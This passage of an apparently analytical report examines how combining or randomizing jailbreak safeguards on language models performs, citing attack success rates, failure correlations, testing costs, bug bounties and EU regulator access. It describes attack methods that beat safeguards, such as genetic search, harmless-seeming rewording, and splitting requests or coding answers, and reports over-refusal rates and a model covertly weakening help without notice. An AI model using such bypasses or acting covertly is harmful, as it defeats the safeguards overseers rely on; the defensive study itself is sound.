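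To answer the question about requests, the researchers measured how much results agreed without safeguards by running the genetic search three times against unprotected Vicuna. The correlation between two runs averaged 0.62, because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. None was clearly different from 0.62, so the experiment provided no evidence that any two of these safeguards shared a special weakness or were usefully diverse.

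Correlations with the guard model were much lower, from 0.01 to 0.11, because the guard stopped almost everything the genetic search produced, which left few failures to compare.

The researchers then gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, taken from the final results of all their genetic searches on Vicuna. The guard model blocked 786 of them. The middle-layer probe blocked 30, the check for odd text blocked seven, and the likelihood filter and early-layer probe blocked none, so those last two failed on exactly the same prompts. The middle-layer probe had caught 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, so it could detect most harmful requests until an attacker disguised them.

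The attacks succeeded at these rates on Vicuna:

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Check for odd text | 74% | 24% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| System prompt | 75% | 7% |
| SmoothLLM | 65% | 19% |

The guard model appears to stop nearly all attacks from the genetic search, but it barely reduced the success of the rewriting attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard recognized the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewriting attack used a language model to reword the requests to seem harmless.

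The system prompt, by contrast, was useless against the genetic search but reduced the success of the rewriting attack by about two thirds. The two safeguards therefore failed on different attacks, and a company that had tested them only with the genetic search would have discarded the system prompt. However, the rewriting attack tried a median of only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search. A longer rewriting attack might have beaten the system prompt too.

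### Attacking the whole stack

With all seven safeguards, the genetic search succeeded on 2.3% of attempts, too close to the 3% for the guard model alone to show whether the other six helped. Without the guard model, the other six together let 57% through, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted the requests that had beaten each of the six in separate tests, which gave a predicted rate of only 47%. The four pairs of safeguards they tested also did worse than predicted, and none did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

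The researchers attribute these gaps to safeguards interacting with one another. But luck in the search could explain much of the difference. One run against unprotected Vicuna succeeded on 74% of requests. With a correlation of 0.62 between runs, the formula implies that two runs would both succeed on only

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of requests. A company that counted only the requests that succeeded in both runs would conclude that it had gained protection, although neither run faced a safeguard. The two probes show the same pattern. Separate tests predicted that 67% of attempts would get past both, while the actual figure was 75%. Whatever the reason for the gap, separate tests made the stack look safer than it was.

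Interference is much clearer in the tests on harmless requests, which involved no search and gave the same results every time. Without safeguards, Vicuna refused 8% of 100 harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. When the researchers tested the safeguards separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of the requests. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that Vicuna had answered with each safeguard alone. The stack answered only two of another 400 harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals.

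The combination of the system prompt and SmoothLLM probably caused many of the extra refusals. The system prompt makes the model more cautious, and SmoothLLM garbles the request. With both in place, the model may refuse requests that it would answer with either one alone.

Llama 2 was a poor subject for the experiment because it was so cautious. It refused half of the 100 harmless requests even without safeguards, and all of them with the full stack. The genetic search succeeded on only 15% of harmful requests against unprotected Llama 2, too few to give a stable correlation. But prompts developed against SmoothLLM worked on the unprotected model 42% of the time. To beat SmoothLLM, the search had to find prompts that survived random changes, and these were stronger in general. Adding a safeguard can therefore lead attackers to better jailbreaks, which they can use wherever that safeguard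 is absent.

### Better results from stacking

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, found more benefit in combining safeguards. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, then tested the combinations against five of the attacks. Two guard models that check answers, Llama Guard and WildGuard, reduced attack success by 67% and 71% separately and by 84% together. If their misses had been independent, the combined reduction would have been about 90%, so they missed the same jailbreaks more often than chance would predict, but each still caught some that the other missed.

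Luo and Han's strongest recommended stack, which included five guard models, reduced attack success by 97% on older models and by 96 to 100% on two newer ones. On the newer models, it wrongly refused about 8% of borderline but harmless requests. A lighter pair of guard models refused only 1.2% of such requests and reduced attack success by 85 to 90%. But Luo and Han chose the five attacks because they worked well on unprotected models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model also stopped about 96% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped a smaller share when they tried a different attack method.

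The most heavily tested combination comes from Anthropic. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models trained on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved them to protect against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's previous system had one classifier that read only the prompt and another that read only the answer. Attackers beat both by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by getting the model to answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic replaced the two with one that reads the answer together with the prompt.

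To compare the systems, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight forbidden questions. It counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. The attackers found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the new one. The systems protected different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but one classifier that sees the whole conversation seems to have done better than two that each see half.

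Cunningham and colleagues then looked for a second safeguard to complement this kind of classifier. They trained a probe that reads all of the protected model's layers and updates its score as the model writes. They compared it with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The larger classifier's scores agreed less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more jailbreaks than combining it with the smaller classifier. The probe added almost no computation because it reuses numbers that the protected model has already computed.

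In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the classifier. The system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. During this trial, the system only recorded what it would have blocked. The 0.05% rate is an average across all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous science. In an earlier test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

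Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model.

This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that adding the probe made it harder. In the previous version, one classifier screened exchanges and a separate one judged the suspicious ones, and attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. At that rate, attackers would find an average of 1.7 in 198,000 attempts and would have about a 48% chance of finding no more than one. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the final system needed about an eighth as much.

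No jailbreak from the paid program got answers to all eight questions on that previous version either. But experts working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A public bounty program may therefore miss what a better-equipped attacker would find.

### Why did the probes work for Anthropic?

Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes added almost nothing, while Anthropic's became half of its best combination. One likely reason is that Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes checked the prompt, which an attacker can keep rewriting, while Anthropic's probe also checks the answer as the model writes it. Even if the request looks innocent, a useful answer about a weapon has to contain the dangerous information in some form. Anthropic's probe also reads every layer, and it missed more jailbreaks when Cunningham and colleagues tried using fewer.

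Combining scores can also preserve information that is lost when each safeguard decides separately. Suppose two safeguards rate exchanges from 0 to 1, and each blocks anything above 0.8. A jailbreak that scores 0.7 on both gets through, even though both scores are fairly high. A system that blocks any average above 0.65 would catch it. That system would also allow a harmless request that scores 0.9 on one safeguard and 0.1 on the other, for an average of 0.5, whereas separate decisions would block it. But when scores are averaged, an attacker can offset a high score on one safeguard with a very low score on the other. In Anthropic's system, a jailbreak that keeps the probe's score low never reaches the classifier.

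The two studies also measured diversity differently. Alotaibi and Ahmed developed new attacks against each safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on a fixed collection of old attacks, none of them designed to beat the probe. Safeguards can score old jailbreaks differently and still share a weakness that a new search for attacks would find, as happened with the three image classifiers that Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked. The 1,736 hours of testing partly address this concern, because the attackers were targeting the combined system.

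The correlation between safeguards' failures is hard to measure directly because good safeguards rarely fail. Butler and Finelli made this objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no practical experiment can establish that extremely rare failures are independent. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of jailbreaks. Out of 1,000 jailbreaks, both would miss an average of 0.1 if their failures were independent and 1.1 if the correlation were 0.1. In the second case, there would still be about a one in three chance of seeing no joint failure. A company could collect more jailbreaks, but a new method of attack can change the correlation, just as it changed the guard model's success.

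## What do varied safeguards cost in consistency, testing and trust?

A company that gives everyone the same safeguard has only one to test, repair and explain. If it uses a hundred variants, it must either repeat much of this work for each one or know less about how its safeguards behave.

### Testing a hundred variants

Suppose a company wants to show that attacks beat its safeguard less than once in 1,000 attempts. It runs n attempts and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of this clean result would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

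n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.

About 3,000 attempts without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Testing a hundred variants separately takes 300,000 attempts. Even then, if all hundred had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about five would pass by luck. To be 95% sure that none would pass by luck, the company would need about 7,600 attempts on each variant, or 760,000 in total.

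The company could instead draw a random variant for each attempt and stop after 3,000 attempts. If none succeeded, that would limit the average failure rate, but an average of 1 in 1,000 could mean 99 perfect variants and one that fails 10% of the time. With 1,000 variants, one could fail every time while the others never fail. An attacker who keeps opening accounts until one has a weak variant would then succeed more often than the average rate.

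Memory randomization avoids most of this problem because one random layout is about as hard to guess as another. In *Security through Diversity*, Larsen, Brunthaler and Franz (2014) suggest that vendors of diversified programs run their automatic tests on several variants instead of one unvaried copy. They think simple changes, such as inserting instructions that do nothing, are safe because they rely on mature parts of the compiler. Retraining a language model gives no such assurance. When researchers attacked nine versions of one model with images, one version was unexpectedly much more resistant than the others.

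These calculations also treat attacks as random draws from a fixed collection, whereas real attackers search for weaknesses. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's latest classifier system. The same effort on each of a hundred variants would take about 87 years of full-time work.

Even a single variant needs repeated tests, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds. Another model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once across the 20 answers for 18 to 28% of requests.

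On Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends ten answers per request when a test mixes temperatures, though one is enough at temperature zero. Collecting ten answers to each of his 876 requests from each of a hundred variants would produce 876,000 answers to judge.

### Jailbreak reports that staff can't reproduce

Diversified software has a similar problem with crash reports. A crash report contains the address of the instruction the program had reached and the contents of its registers and stack. The developer's server uses this to find the faulty line of source code and count how many people have hit the same bug. Larsen and colleagues explain in their survey that both tasks become harder when every copy has its own layout, because one bug then produces many different reports.

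Storing the information needed to interpret every copy's crash reports would take a lot of space. One proposed solution is to convert each report into the one an unvaried copy would have sent. *ΔBreakpad* (2017) extends Google's crash-reporting system to handle programs with varied code and stack layouts, with minimal overhead.

Nobody has an equivalent conversion for jailbreaks. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that works every time on their own account, but on only five of the company's hundred variants. Staff who try it on a random variant will see it fail 95% of the time. They would need 59 random draws for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. After a repair, they would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the prompt works on fewer than 5% of variants.

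Companies that run bug bounties would also have to rewrite their terms. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection in its Safety Bug Bounty only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. An injection that worked against 10% of safeguard variants wouldn't qualify, even though it would take over about 100 of every 1,000 agents that read an infected web page.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt to get answers to all ten test questions from a clean chat. If a new safeguard variant were drawn for each question, a prompt that beat 90% of variants would pass the whole test only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. OpenAI (2026) raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, in a private program whose rules specify which model versions count. With varied safeguards, the rules would also have to specify a variant, or the share of variants that a prompt must beat.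 Otherwise, two researchers who submitted the same trick against different variants might both expect the reward.

Judging how serious a jailbreak is would become harder too. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
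- how easily an attacker can find or obtain it

The scale measures whether a jailbreak is universal, but not whether it transfers to other deployments. A company with varied safeguards would need to know both.

### Different answers to the same question

Suppose each of a hundred variants wrongly refuses 1% of harmless questions, and their mistakes are independent. The average user gets as many false refusals as with one fixed safeguard with the same error rate. But about 63% of harmless questions (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would trigger a refusal from at least one variant, compared with the same 1% for everyone under the fixed safeguard. Two colleagues with different variants who asked the same harmless questions would get different treatment on about 2% of them.

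Real disagreements between variants would probably mostly involve ambiguous requests. In Erik Larsen's tests, 89% of the requests involving copyright had unstable verdicts, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Anthropic says the cybersecurity classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 have a "safety margin" that by design blocks many low-risk requests, such as some for scanning publicly accessible systems. Variants with different margins would mostly disagree about such requests, so security professionals would notice the inconsistency more than most people.

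Refusals already differ between users even without randomized safeguards. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black. When the instruction was written in African American or Singaporean English instead, refusals fell almost to zero. The researchers drafted the dialect instructions with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guides, so native speakers' wording might have a different effect.

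The choice of model can affect refusals more than the user's identity does. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models harmless classification tasks, with prompts that included one of 15 personas. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and Qwen2.5 32B never did. Differences between personas were smaller, with average refusal rates ranging from about 4% for an able-bodied person to 15% for a Black person. Personas mattered less in more capable models.

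If a company answered each user with a randomly chosen model, some users would by chance get a more cautious model than others. Variants of a single model should differ much less than Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 do. Random assignment doesn't single out a group, but some variants might handle a dialect worse than others, so the company would also have to check each variant for this problem.

Inconsistency may also reduce trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), some participants became more confident in an answer after ChatGPT gave it several times. They also said that changed answers affected how much they relied on it. This was a small exploratory study of factual answers, so it is only indirect evidence about refusals.

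A dispute in June 2026 shows more clearly how users react to safeguards that act without their knowledge. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a 319-page technical document disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers, including safety experts who usually agree with the company, objected within hours. By the next day, Anthropic had promised to make the restriction visible.

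Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for using hidden safeguards. The company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them, while it could target hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false refusals. It now calls that choice "the wrong tradeoff".

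Critics of the Fable safeguard, which was not randomized, objected to its secrecy, not to inconsistent refusals. A company that varies its safeguards can still tell users whenever it blocks something, and it can disclose that variants exist, since only the keys need to stay secret. But it would struggle to explain why it blocked one person's question and answered a colleague's identical one, because a full explanation would reveal how their variants differ.

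### When every service refuses the same person

Uniform safeguards can be unfair too. Researchers have made this argument mostly about hiring and similar decisions, in studies of algorithmic monoculture, where many organizations rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models employers who rank job applicants and shows that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse hires overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the methods each employer would otherwise use.

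In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argued that one employer's arbitrary decision may not wrong anyone, but the same arbitrary rule used across a whole industry can shut an applicant out of it. They considered randomness as a possible remedy.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to measure the problem. They compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently, much as Knight and Leveson did with their students' programs. Sharing training data made these joint failures more common.

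The same reasoning applies to false refusals. Suppose a nurse can ask five AI services about a drug overdose, and each wrongly refuses 1% of nurses. If all five use the same safeguard, one nurse in 100 gets no answer from any of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 5% of nurses are refused at least once, but only one in ten billion is refused by all five. A single refusal is a nuisance, but the nurse can ask another service.

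This is a good argument for variety, but variety also helps attackers. The nurse needs only one of the five services to answer, and so does someone who wants instructions for a poison.

The nurse also needs a way to reach another variant. If a company assigns each account a fixed variant, someone may get the same false refusal every day without learning that most people get an answer. The company could offer a second opinion from another variant, but it would have to limit these requests, or attackers would use them as extra attempts. Letting users appeal to a person would avoid this problem but cost more, as it does when players dispute unexplained bans.

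### Which variant would a regulator test?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check its provider's compliance with the law when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may talk with the provider about its internal safeguards.

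Neither this article nor the more detailed rules adopted in July mention variants or keys. An evaluator with an ordinary account might see only one variant. If ten of a hundred variants were weak, that evaluator would have a 90% chance of missing all ten. A company could even assign the evaluator its strongest variant.

The detailed rules seem broad enough to prevent this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have, if that is appropriate to the evaluation. Companies must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. If employees can select a variant for testing,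 the Commission can probably demand the same ability.

It is less clear whether a company must give an evaluator its keys. The evaluator could select each variant from a list and test it on the company's servers without learning the keys. But to confirm that customers receive those variants, the evaluator would also need to see which variant each deployment uses.

Disclosing the keys would create another place where they could leak. The regulation requires outside experts to keep sensitive information confidential and maintain security protocols. If a key leaked anyway, the company could replace it.

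The Commission can require a company to disable logs of the Commission's access where this is necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The company would then have no record of which variant the evaluator had tested, which could make failures harder to repair. Evaluators would therefore need to see an identifier for the variant, so that they could include it in their findings.

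### Ways to limit the costs

Software variants take less time to produce if developers make the random changes late in the process. Larsen and colleagues found that a new variant of the Firefox browser took an hour and 41 minutes when they repeated the full process, but 25 minutes when they reused the work common to all variants and made the random changes near the end. They also suggest building a stock of variants when cloud computing is cheap. If demand exceeded the stock, a vendor could occasionally give two customers the same copy, which would slightly weaken the protection.

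For a language model, the equivalent is to vary a small detector instead of the whole model. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a hundred variants would take up 14 terabytes. The company would have to keep the variants loaded on expensive hardware to answer quickly. It would also process many users' requests together somewhat less efficiently, because requests for different variants would need different weights. A simple probe that reads 8,192 numbers from each of 80 layers needs only about 655,000 weights, or 1.3 megabytes, so a hundred probes would fit in 131 megabytes.

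Varying only the detectors also reduces the computation needed for some tests. The company can run each test prompt through the model once and score the result with all hundred detectors, so the 300,000 checks would need only 3,000 runs of the model. Users would all get the same model, and only the decision to block would differ. But the company would still need to search for new attacks against each detector, and detectors trained on similar examples may miss the same jailbreaks.

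Using fewer variants reduces both kinds of testing. Five variants would need 15,000 attempts instead of 300,000, and searching for attacks on all five would be much more practical. But an attacker whose accounts get variants at random would encounter all five after opening about 11 accounts on average, compared with about 519 to encounter all of a hundred variants. This difference matters little if most jailbreaks that beat a few variants beat all of them.

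A company could also keep tested variants in reserve and switch to one when a jailbreak leaks. Companies already test safeguards before using them. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a challenge to find universal jailbreaks for classifiers that the company had not yet deployed publicly.

Logging the key would make reports easier to reproduce. The company could record which variant handled each request and show the user a reference number with every refusal. Staff could then use the number to rerun the prompt on the same variant, before and after a repair. The number should be random, because attackers might otherwise use it to identify accounts with the same variant.

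The log would be valuable to an attacker. Larsen and colleagues recommend generating each variant of a diversified program from a secret seed, so that the vendor can recreate the variant exactly to patch it. The customer's copy would hold half of the seed and the vendor's server the other half, so an attacker would have to steal both. A company that hosts a language model could similarly split its keys between two separate systems.

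Even with the right key, a jailbreak may not work every time. Erik Larsen found that the verdict on 5 to 12% of harmful requests changed between runs at temperature zero, a setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word. He attributes this partly to small differences in how graphics processors calculate and partly to inconsistent judging. Staff would still have to run a reported prompt several times before concluding that it doesn't work.
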